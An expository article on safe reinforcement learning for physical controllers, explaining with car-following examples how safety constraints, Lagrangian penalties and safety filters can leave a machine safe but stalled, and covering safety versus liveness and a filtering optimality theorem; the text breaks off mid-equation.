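# Safe but undesired behaviour in learned controllers

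## What a safe controller is, and how it can still fail at its task

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does from moment to moment, such as how hard a car brakes or where a drone flies. Engineers can write its rules by hand or use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Some actions could wreck the machine or hurt someone, so engineers usually add safety constraints, which are conditions the controller must meet whatever its score, such as never touching the car ahead.

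A controller can meet all of these conditions and still do its job badly. Its behaviour is then safe but undesired. For example, it may stand still on an open road, brake for no reason, or drop further and further behind the vehicle it should follow. A typical safety constraint does not rule this out, because it covers only what must not happen, while the score measures how well the controller does its job.

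### Reward, return and policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes learning as a loop. At each time step, the learner receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, a single number that grades what just happened. For a car, the state might include its speed and the distance to the car in front, and the action might be an acceleration. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy. A policy can fix one action per state or give each action a probability, which helps in training because the learner then tries actions it would otherwise never discover.

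Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. At 0, only the next reward counts. A reward ten steps later keeps about 35 per cent of its value at 0.9 and about 90 per cent at 0.99. Bista's example is a drone that provides wireless coverage and is low on battery. Hovering over a crowd of users earns reward at once, while flying off to recharge earns less for a while but lets the mission continue. A learner that weighs only the next reward hovers until the battery runs out. With $\gamma$ close to 1, it can learn to leave and recharge before that happens.

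The engineer wanted a drone that provides good coverage, or a car that keeps up with traffic, but training maximises a formula that stands in for that goal. Bista warns that when the formula and the goal differ, the result can be mathematically optimal but wrong in practice. If the drone's reward puts too much weight on saving energy, the drone saves energy and avoids crashes but serves its users poorly.

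### A car that follows another car

A small driving problem illustrates this, using numbers from the simulated platoon in *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020). Every car can drive at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h). At each time unit, taken here as one second, the follower can speed up at 2 m/s², hold its speed, or brake at 2 m/s². A gap of 5 m or less counts as unsafe, and a gap above 200 m counts as too large.

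Bloem and colleagues attached a negative reward to both limits, but only the lower one, 5 m, guards against a collision. At the upper limit, 200 m, the follower has merely stopped following. Suppose an engineer makes the lower limit the safety constraint and treats the upper one as part of the task. Every state is then unsafe, safe but undesired, or desired. The gap alone does not determine which, since a car stopped 30 m behind a moving leader is safe but is not doing its task.

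| Gap | Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | Unsafe |
| 30 m | 0 m/s | 20 m/s | Safe but undesired: the follower stalls |
| 230 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | Safe but undesired: the follower has fallen behind |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | Desired |
| 30 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | Desired: the leader waits at a light, and so should the follower |

The stationary follower starts 30 m behind a leader driving at 20 m/s. After $t$ seconds the gap is $30 + 20t$ metres, so it passes 200 m after 8.5 seconds. The safety constraint holds throughout, with a margin that starts at 25 m and grows by 20 m every second. Judged by the constraint alone, the follower becomes safer as it falls further behind, even though it is doing its job worse.

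The task becomes impossible well before 8.5 seconds. Even at full acceleration, the follower needs ten seconds to reach 20 m/s and falls another 100 m behind in that time. Both cars then drive at the same top speed, so the gap never closes unless the leader slows down. Setting off at once therefore leaves the follower 130 m behind. If it waits more than 3.5 seconds, it will end up more than 200 m behind whatever it does next, even though the gap at that moment is only 100 m and nothing looks wrong yet.

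A safety violation can also become unavoidable before it happens. A car at 20 m/s needs 100 m to stop, so if the leader is stationary 60 m ahead, the constraint still holds but a violation is already certain. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore defines two sets. The safe set contains the states that satisfy the constraint now. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy will keep satisfying it forever. If a follower stands still behind a leader that never reverses, its state is in both sets and it never violates the constraint.

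However, this constraint covers only the road ahead. Whether a stopped vehicle is safe depends on where it stops and on what the constraint counts as harm. A car standing in a parking bay endangers nobody. A car stopped in a motorway lane or on a level crossing still meets the constraint, with 30 m of clear road in front, but another vehicle may hit it from behind or from the side. A car stopped across the exit of an ambulance station may delay help to a patient by several minutes, even if nothing hits it. Robotaxis that stop on public roads raise this problem.

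*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) notes that a constraint may protect the machine's surroundings or the machine itself, for example by limiting its temperature. It adds that operators often assume constraints without ever specifying them. A constraint nobody wrote down has no effect on training. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the formal definition from control theory, in which a system is safe *with respect to a set* of states if it never leaves that set once it starts inside. Whether a system counts as safe therefore depends on which set someone chooses.

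### A budget for harm, or a rule for every moment

Researchers mostly write safety constraints in one of two ways. The more common is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Alongside the reward there is a cost for each thing the engineer wants to limit, and the problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return $R$ among those whose expected total cost $C$ stays within a budget $d$:

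$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Training algorithms often handle this by putting a price on cost and adjusting the price as they go.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the budget limits the expected cost, which is an average over runs, and guarantees nothing about any single run. Suppose each second at 5 m or less adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 0.1 per trip. A policy that stays more than 5 m behind the leader on 99 trips out of 100, but spends ten seconds almost touching its bumper on the other, has an average cost of exactly 0.1 and is within budget.

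The alternative is a condition that must hold at every step. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) expresses it as a function of the state that must never exceed zero. For the follower, that function would be 5 m minus the gap, though the two conditions may differ on whether a gap of exactly 5 m is safe. A CMDP with a budget of zero is nearly equivalent, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if practically every run has zero cost.

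The strict version, which tolerates no violations, is harder to train for. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes how existing methods, most of which assume a positive budget, either violate such a constraint or satisfy it with extremely low task performance. The second outcome makes safe but undesired behaviour a practical worry.

The standing follower is safe under either version, because it uses no budget and satisfies the condition at every step, so only the reward can make it move.

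### What a safety filter does

An engineer can also leave the policy unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the machine. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention mechanism that replaces unsafe ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The filter can hand control to a fallback policy meant to keep the system within its constraints, or it can find the permitted action nearest to the proposed one. Bloem and colleagues call their filter a shield. They compute it in advance from a formal model, a finite diagram of the system's modes with clocks attached. One version corrects the policy's choice, and another gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from.

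*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter by two conditions. First, the filter always outputs a safe action, whatever the policy proposes. An action is safe if it keeps the system in states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. Second, if the proposed action is already safe, the filter outputs it unchanged.

When the follower is stopped 30 m behind its leader and proposes to stay stopped, that action is safe, so the second condition requires the filter to allow it. A perfect filter therefore cannot end the stall, though it never causes one.

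The method that Ames and colleagues describe shows the same thing in numbers. Their filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, where "permitted" means that the safety margin may shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as the margin runs out. Simplify the follower so that it sets its speed directly, take the margin to be the gap minus 5 m, and let it shrink by at most half its current size per second. The condition becomes

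$$v_{\text{follower}} \le v_{\text{leader}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{gap} - 5).$$

When the follower is 15 m behind a leader driving at 10 m/s, it may drive at up to 15 m/s. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 20 m/s to 15 m/s but leaves a proposed speed of 0 m/s unchanged, because it sets no minimum speed.

Filters can also reduce task performance. *FAITH* (2026) notes that the smallest change to an action is not necessarily the one that reduces return the least, so a policy that was good on its own may be mediocre behind a filter. Real filters are also imperfect. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines filters that rely only on a learned summary of the sensor data. If a dangerous situation and a harmless one have the same summary, the filter has to treat them alike. If it must also keep the chance of accepting a dangerous action below some level,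 it will refuse some harmless ones.

### Safety and liveness

Computer science has had terms for this problem since the 1970s. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) found that proving the correctness of programs with several processes running at once takes two kinds of proof. One is for safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and the other is for liveness properties, which state that something must happen.

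In Lamport's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. This property holds even if neither process ever takes a step. Lamport remarks that a safety proof can safely include executions in which only one process ever runs, but that these must be excluded before proving liveness. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

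These were informal ideas at first. Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness. In their treatment an execution is an infinite sequence of states and a property is a set of executions. A property $P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ that violates it has gone wrong beyond repair by some finite point. Writing $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states and $\beta$ for any continuation:

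$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P$$

$P$ is a liveness property if no finite beginning $\alpha$ is ever beyond repair:

$$\forall \alpha \;\, \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "follow the leader to the depot without ever coming within 5 m" splits into the safety property "never come within 5 m" and the liveness property "eventually reach the depot". A follower that never moves satisfies the safety property but never reaches the depot.

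*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) states, "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec." This is too strong for a car, because the world around an idle car keeps changing and can make its inaction unsafe. The same text corrects the claim a few lines later by classing a result within two seconds as a safety property. Code that does nothing violates this property at a definite moment, when the two seconds run out.

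The 200 m limit works the same way. If the engineer had written "the gap never exceeds 200 m" into the constraint, the standing follower would have violated it after 8.5 seconds, and falling behind would be a safety failure. Alpern and Schneider also list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, and a program violates it by getting permanently stuck. So standing still satisfies many safety properties, but only those whose bad event requires movement.

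Standing still violates every liveness property that requires progress, such as arriving, catching up or serving a request. Termination is also a liveness property, but a program satisfies it by stopping.

Ames and colleagues apply the distinction between safety and liveness to physical machines. They define safety as staying inside a set of states, and liveness as eventually settling at a goal. They say control theory had long neglected safety in favour of liveness, and they wrote partly to correct that. Designers who add a safety constraint to a learned controller can easily do the opposite and neglect liveness.

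Under these definitions, no finite test can show that a controller violates a liveness property, because a follower that has stood still for an hour might yet set off. Catching a stall therefore requires a deadline or a distance limit, which turns the liveness requirement into a safety property. This is fine as long as the machine can meet the limit. For the cars above, a follower starting from rest 30 m behind a leader at full speed could not meet a limit of 120 m, because the gap would grow to 130 m even if the follower set off immediately.

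### Stalling, falling behind, needless braking and circling

Safe but undesired behaviour takes several forms, and a measurement that detects one can miss another. Stalling means staying at or near standstill when the task requires movement, and it is directly visible in the speed record. It can happen without a vehicle ahead, as when a lone car stays stopped at a green light.

A follower can fall behind its leader while appearing to drive normally, so the failure shows only in the gap between them. A follower that holds a steady 15 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s never comes close to stopping, but the gap grows by 5 m every second. If the gap starts at 30 m, it reaches 200 m after 34 seconds.

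Needless braking is slowing down with no hazard to justify it. Suppose the follower is driving at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at the same speed, and brakes for two seconds before accelerating for two. Its speed drops to 16 m/s and returns to 20 m/s, leaving it 8 m further behind. It cannot recover that distance because it cannot go faster than 20 m/s. After 22 dips, the gap exceeds 200 m. The car behind also has to react to each dip, and a constraint on the gap in front does not account for that risk. Either the policy or an overcautious filter may be responsible. To find out which, an engineer has to compare the actions the policy proposed with the ones the machine carried out.

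Circling is movement without progress towards the goal. A car following another down a single lane has no room to circle, but a delivery robot that drives round and round the same block can keep up a good average speed and avoid collisions without delivering anything. A minimum-speed rule would catch stalling but miss circling. It could even encourage circling, because driving in a loop is an easy way to keep the speed up. A measure tied to the goal, such as the distance still to go, can detect it.

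## What a safety guarantee leaves open

A safety guarantee rules out some policies, and the reward ranks the rest. The guarantee does not ensure that any remaining policy performs the task, or that training will find one that does. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with three policies can show both problems. A theorem from 2025 then shows to what extent a good safety filter can avoid them.

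### How training puts a price on cost

The expected return and cost in a CMDP add up the reward $r_t$ and the cost $c_t$ of every step $t$:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Training has to raise $R(\pi)$ while keeping $C(\pi)$ within the budget $d$, but ordinary reinforcement learning can only push a single number upwards. The Lagrangian method therefore merges the two totals into one score by charging the policy for its cost:

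$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation", because training adjusts it along with the policy. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial with code, sets out the procedure, which repeats four steps:

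1. Run the current policy for a while and record its rewards and costs.
2. Replace each reward $r$ with $r - \lambda c$.
3. Adjust the policy so that it scores better on the new rewards.
4. Adjust the price: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big)$.

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty weight rises while the policy is over its harm limit and falls while it is under. The weight cannot fall below zero, because a negative weight would reward the policy for causing harm.

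### Idle, careful or fast

Suppose a car has only three policies to choose from: idling, with a return of 0 and a cost of 0; careful driving, with a return of 6 and a cost of 10; and fast driving, with a return of 10 and a cost of 50. The car may also mix policies by picking one at random before each trip, since the budget limits only the average cost.

| Budget | Best choice | Return | Price that supports it |
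|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Idle on every trip | 0 | 0.6 or more |
| 5 | Idle on half the trips, careful on the other half | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | Careful on every trip | 6 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 25 | Careful on five trips in eight, fast on three | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | Fast on every trip | 10 | 0 to 0.1 |

With a budget of 0, idling is the correct solution to the problem the engineer posed, so better training would not change it. A fourth policy with a return of 5 and no cost would be better than idling. A zero budget therefore causes idling only when all useful driving incurs some cost, which depends on what the engineer counts as cost.

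With a budget of 5, the best policy leaves the car standing on every second trip, which the average return of 3 does not show. With a budget of 25, the average cost is $\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 50 = 25$, as required, but each fast trip has a cost of 50, twice the budget.

The values of $\lambda$ in the last column come from comparing the three scores. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it drops out, leaving 0 for idling, $6 - 10\lambda$ for careful driving and $10 - 50\lambda$ for fast driving. Careful driving scores higher than fast driving once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1, where both score 5. Idling scores higher than careful driving once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6, where both score 0. Careful driving is the best choice only when $\lambda$ is between 0.1 and 0.6. The learner drives fast below that range, for example at 0.05, and idles above it, for example at 0.7.

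A budget of 25 requires a penalty weight of exactly 0.1. At that weight, careful driving, fast driving and every mixture of the two have the same score, so the weight cannot steer the learner to the right mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general weakness of the method. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in a third place. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards singles out that policy. The paper proves that an agent that keeps updating the penalty weight while it acts will meet its constraints in the long run and come close to the best return. However, one cannot stop the updates and rely on the policy in use at that moment.

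With a budget of 25, the penalty weight hovers around 0.1 and the learner alternates between careful and fast driving. When training stops, the car is left with a policy that is either always careful or always fast. With a budget of 5, the penalty weight hovers around 0.6, and the final policy may never move the car.

### When the price overshoots

In one example, the budget is 10, the penalty weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.01. The learner begins with fast driving, which is 40 over budget, so the penalty weight rises to 0.4. If the learner responds at once, it switches to careful driving, which meets the budget exactly, and the penalty weight stays at 0.4.

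Real policies change gradually. Suppose the learner needs three rounds to change its behaviour. The penalty weight rises to 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.2 while the car is still driving fast, and at 1.2 the best response is to stand still. Idling is only 10 under budget, so the weight falls by just 0.1 per round. It takes seven rounds to drop below 0.6, and in that time the learner gathers no new experience of careful driving.

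Under the update rule, the Lagrange multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall. Cost cannot be negative, so with a budget of $d$ the multiplier can fall by at most $\eta d$ per round, whereas a policy with very high cost can raise it by much more. Halving the budget halves how fast the multiplier can fall, and with a budget of 0 it never falls. A tight budget therefore makes the constraint harder to meet and also makes an overshoot last longer.

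Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the overshoot using control theory. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty on cost, adds up past violations. This makes it an integral controller, a type that tends to oscillate when badly tuned. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the violation ends. They add one term that responds to the size of the current violation and another that responds to how quickly cost is growing. In a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, this damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations. They focused on the periods when cost is above the limit, but the periods below it also matter because the policy then gets less return than the limit would allow.

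Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that controllers using this remedy still oscillate, react late and depend heavily on their settings. Some newer methods use a neural network to compute a separate penalty weight for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network can set this weight too high in safe regions near hazards. For a car following another, those regions would include ordinary following distances.

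Too high a penalty can stop a simulated robot from moving. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial describes training HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on average motor torque. With the penalty weight fixed at 10 or 100, the robot applied no torque and never walked. With a learned weight, it walked forward and stayed within the limit.

The point at which the penalty per unit of cost becomes too high varies from task to task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1000 in five simulated environments. The policy kept more than 75 per cent of its unconstrained return at penalties up to 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. The limit was 10 in HalfCheetah, the same penalty at which the tutorial's robot stood still. However, the two experiments measured cost differently, and the effect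 of a given penalty depends on the unit of cost. If every cost in the three-policy example were ten times larger, careful driving would be best only at penalties between 0.01 and 0.06.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which presents a widely used set of simulated safety tasks, notes that a high initial penalty multiplier for safety violations makes exploration safer but may interfere with completing the task.

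### The separation theorem

A safety filter offers a way to avoid pricing altogether. Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter can take care of safety while the learner concentrates on return, and that the combination loses nothing in the long run. They start from a problem they call a safety-critical Markov decision process. It has a set $\mathcal{F}$ of failure states, and a policy must avoid them with certainty:

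$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big[s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\big] = 1.$$

The theorem must also exclude states from which a failure is already unavoidable. A set of states is controlled-invariant if, from each of its states, some policy can keep the system inside the set forever. The largest such set that contains no failure state is the maximal controlled-invariant safe set, $\Omega^*$. For the follower that brakes at 2 m/s², stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/4$ metres. Behind a parked leader, $\Omega^*$ therefore contains the states in which the gap exceeds $5 + v^2/4$ metres. At a gap of 60 m, the speed must be below about 14.8 m/s. $\Omega^*$ depends on what the best possible policy could do, whereas the feasible set of Hao and colleagues depends on what one particular policy will do.

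Write $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the actions that are certain to keep the system in $\Omega^*$ from state $s$. In symbols, the two conditions for a perfect filter $\phi$ are

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The authors then make the filter part of the environment. In this filtered process the learner may propose any action $a$, the machine carries out $\phi(s,a)$, and the learner receives the resulting state and reward without needing to know that a filter exists. The theorem assumes that training starts inside $\Omega^*$, that the environment and rewards do not change over time, that rewards stay within fixed limits, and that a perfect filter exists. It then makes three claims:

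- Whatever policies the algorithm tries during training, the system never leaves $\Omega^*$.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered process.
- If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the same policy, run behind the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original problem.

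The safety claim follows directly from the definition of the filter. Convergence carries over because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process, just with different dynamics. The last claim needs an argument about values. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the best return available from it, and it equals the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. For a perfect filter,

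$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big[ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big] \;=\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \Big].$$

The left side describes a learner that may propose any action to the filter, and the right side describes one restricted to safe actions. Suppose the follower can accelerate at +2, 0 or −2 m/s², only 0 and −2 are safe, and the filter turns +2 into 0. The learner behind the filter then chooses among 0, 0 and −2, while the restricted learner chooses between 0 and −2. The duplicate 0 does not change the maximum. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the equation for the values has exactly one solution, so the best return from every state is the same for both learners.

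The equality depends on both conditions. If a filter blocks some safe actions, the left side has fewer options than the right, so the best return with the filter may be lower.

### The experiments in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated two-wheeled car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car earns reward for approaching and reaching a target, and it must avoid four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle, and it must not cross a wall.

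The standard method for computing the largest safe set fails above six state dimensions, and the car's observations have 40 dimensions in one task and 72 in the other. The researchers therefore used approximations built on a learned fallback policy. Their value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate how safe a state is. Their rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car safely slows almost to a stop.

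They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, to train a policy behind each filter. They compared the results with unfiltered SAC, where a violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which uses a CMDP budget. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered policies reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. CPO was well behind after 100,000 steps and caught up only with longer training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with the highest return, above even the fully trained CPO. The researchers suggest that an unfiltered learner crashes often when it drives fast near a wall, while the filtered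 learner spends its time on productive driving.

These results fit the theorem, but they come from one simulated car on two tasks with fixed obstacles, where a stopped car is always safe. Both tasks reward progress or speed, so the car gets no reward for idling. The experiments therefore could not show what a filter does when the reward favours standing still.

Nobody trained the fallback policy to stop, but it learned to halt near obstacles or to turn on the spot until they were out of view. When the filter intervenes, it replaces a dangerous action with a safe but undesired one. The filtered car presumably did well because its policy learned to trigger the filter rarely.

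### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem measures loss against the best safe policy. If the cost in the three-policy example stood for collisions, and the car had no policies beyond those three, idling would be the only safe policy. With a perfect filter, the car would then never move, and its loss under the theorem would be zero.

The theorem also takes the reward as given. It rules out losses caused by the filter, but not those caused by a reward that ranks policies differently from the people who use the car. For example, if a follower's reward consists only of a penalty for accelerating and braking, standing still behind a departing leader earns the highest possible return, and successful training behind a perfect filter will produce that behaviour.

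The guarantee also does not ensure that training will succeed. The convergence claim holds only if the algorithm's usual requirements, such as sufficient exploration, are still met with the filter in place. The proof's examples include Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, which is very different from a neural network that controls a robot. The theorem does not show how long convergence takes.

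Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* how a filter can hinder learning even when it does not lower the best achievable return. They study filters that replace an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. Many different proposals then become the same action and earn the same reward, an effect they call action aliasing. Suppose a follower may not currently accelerate, and its best action is to brake gently at 0.5 m/s². Proposals to accelerate at 2 m/s² and 1 m/s² both become 0. Lowering the proposal from 2 to 1 brings it closer to the best action but does not change the reward, so the learner gets no signal to keep lowering it.

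Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated this for a single state of a simulated quadrotor that had to keep its balance. After 50 updates the policy was still proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's corrected action was not the best safe one, although that one had been available throughout. The problem depends on how accurately the learner estimates the value of its actions, and errors in that estimate can help because they break up the flat region.

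A common remedy is to penalise the policy for each correction, in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. This often improves results, but training then maximises the return minus the penalties, and the theorem applies to that quantity instead. A policy can raise it by staying well away from any situation in which the filter might act, which for a follower could mean staying far behind the leader.

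### Permissive and restrictive filters

In practice, the most important assumption is that the filter is perfect. A restrictive filter also blocks some safe actions. Suppose a filter prevents every collision but caps the follower's speed at 15 m/s. Even the best policy then falls behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s.

Filters become restrictive for several reasons. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) checks a limited number of possible manoeuvres and intervenes if it finds no safe one, so with too few samples it may intervene even when a safe manoeuvre exists. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, point out that engineers often build classical shields from a deliberately pessimistic model of the environment, because the guarantee has to hold even where they know little. Their method allows an action as long as the risk of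 eventual failure stays below a chosen limit, which permits more actions but requires the system to accept some risk.

Missing information has the same effect, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* quantifies it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian had a planner steer a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze in which a block, visible only in the camera image, appeared at random. When a filter rejected an action, the ball braked.

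The researchers built three filters that worked from learned summaries of the sensor data, and set each to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. The first used the same summary as the planner, the second used a similar summary also trained to predict danger, and the third used a separate summary trained only for safety. A reference filter received the block's exact position from the simulator.

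The table shows the share of safe actions in recorded data that each filter rejected, and the outcomes of the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach its goal. "Stopped" means the ball neither reached its goal nor hit anything within 60 actions. The contact figures cover the remaining episodes.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goal reached | Stopped | Hit a wall or the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
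| None | 0% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Planner's own summary | 30% | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Summary also trained on danger | 32% | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Separate safety summary | 19% | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Exact state (reference) | 26% | 74% | 22% | 4% |

The planner's own summary did not record where the block was, so the filter that used it had to treat blocked and open paths alike. That filter prevented all contacts in these episodes, but it also cut the share of successful episodes almost in half. The filter that used the separate safety summary did not reduce the number of goals the planner reached. This supports the idea behind the theorem, although the setting differs because nobody retrained the planner to work with a filter.

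The reference filter refused nearly as many safe actions as the planner's own summary did, but stopped the ball far less often. The outcome evidently depends on which actions a filter refuses, not only on what share.

The reference filter also shows how little a good filter does for the task. It cut the share of episodes that ended in a contact from 28 to 4 per cent, but raised the share that reached the goal by only two percentage points. On balance, it turned most of the crashes into standstills, which are safer but still leave the ball short of the goal.

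### When filtering does cost performance

Before the theorem, researchers commonly assumed that filtering must reduce performance. This assumption is well supported when an engineer adds a filter to a finished policy. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad observed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) that moving each action to the nearest safe one does not in general give the best safe policy if training did not account for the correction. The size of the loss depends on the problem. *FAITH* adds that when no safe action exists, the nearest-action rule does not identify the least harmful one.

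*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) puts a limit on the loss. If $\pi$ is the finished policy and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the same policy behind the filter, then

$$R(\tilde{\pi}) \ge R(\pi) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta}.$$

Here $A$ is the most that a single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's usual behaviour, and $\delta$ measures how far the filter shifts the policy's choices in the worst state. The maximum loss shrinks as the filter changes less, but the bound is weak in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $A = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it allows a loss of about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the whole return cannot exceed 100, so the bound provides no guarantee here.

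The clearest evidence comes from *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) by Wu, Yang and colleagues, a team that includes three of the theorem's four authors. They had four-legged robots play a touchdown game in which each tries to reach the other's line, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. Because the original theorem covers only a single agent, they first proved a version for two opponents. Like the original, this version assumes perfect filters, and the effect of imperfect ones remains an open question.

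One experiment compared robots trained with a safety filter from the start to robots given the same filter only after training. In the symmetric game, adding the filter afterwards made the robots up to 22.4 percentage points safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding it afterwards lowered the win rates of robots from three of the four training methods by 10 to 22 points, even though violations had previously made them lose games. The robots trained with the filter won 77.5 per cent of their games in this version, more than any other group.

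According to Wu and colleagues, the difference arises because a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter keeps interrupting it. The older view is therefore right about filters added after training, but the theorem and these experiments are both evidence against it for filters that are present throughout, provided that the filter is permissive enough.

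The policy trained with CPO was passive even though it had no filter. In ten trials in which a real robot defended against a human, it never broke a safety rule, but it wandered across the field and never held the attacker off until time ran out.

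## How safety filters and cautious forecasts bring a controller to a halt

A perfect filter does not reduce performance if the learner can adapt to it, but many machines run a controller designed without the filter in mind. The machine can then stand still even though both parts work as intended, because the controller pushes it towards the goal and the filter cancels that push. Robots that move among people can also stall because their forecasts leave no safe path.

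### Control barrier functions

The filter that Ames and colleagues describe relies on a control barrier function, which expresses how safe a state is as a single number. The machine follows the equation

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change and $u$ is the action. The term $f(x)$ describes how the state changes with no action, and $g(x)$ describes what the action adds. The barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.

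The machine stays safe as long as $h$ never drops below zero. The gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ grows fastest, and $h$ changes at the rate $\nabla h^{\top}\dot{x}$. The filter therefore requires

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)),$$

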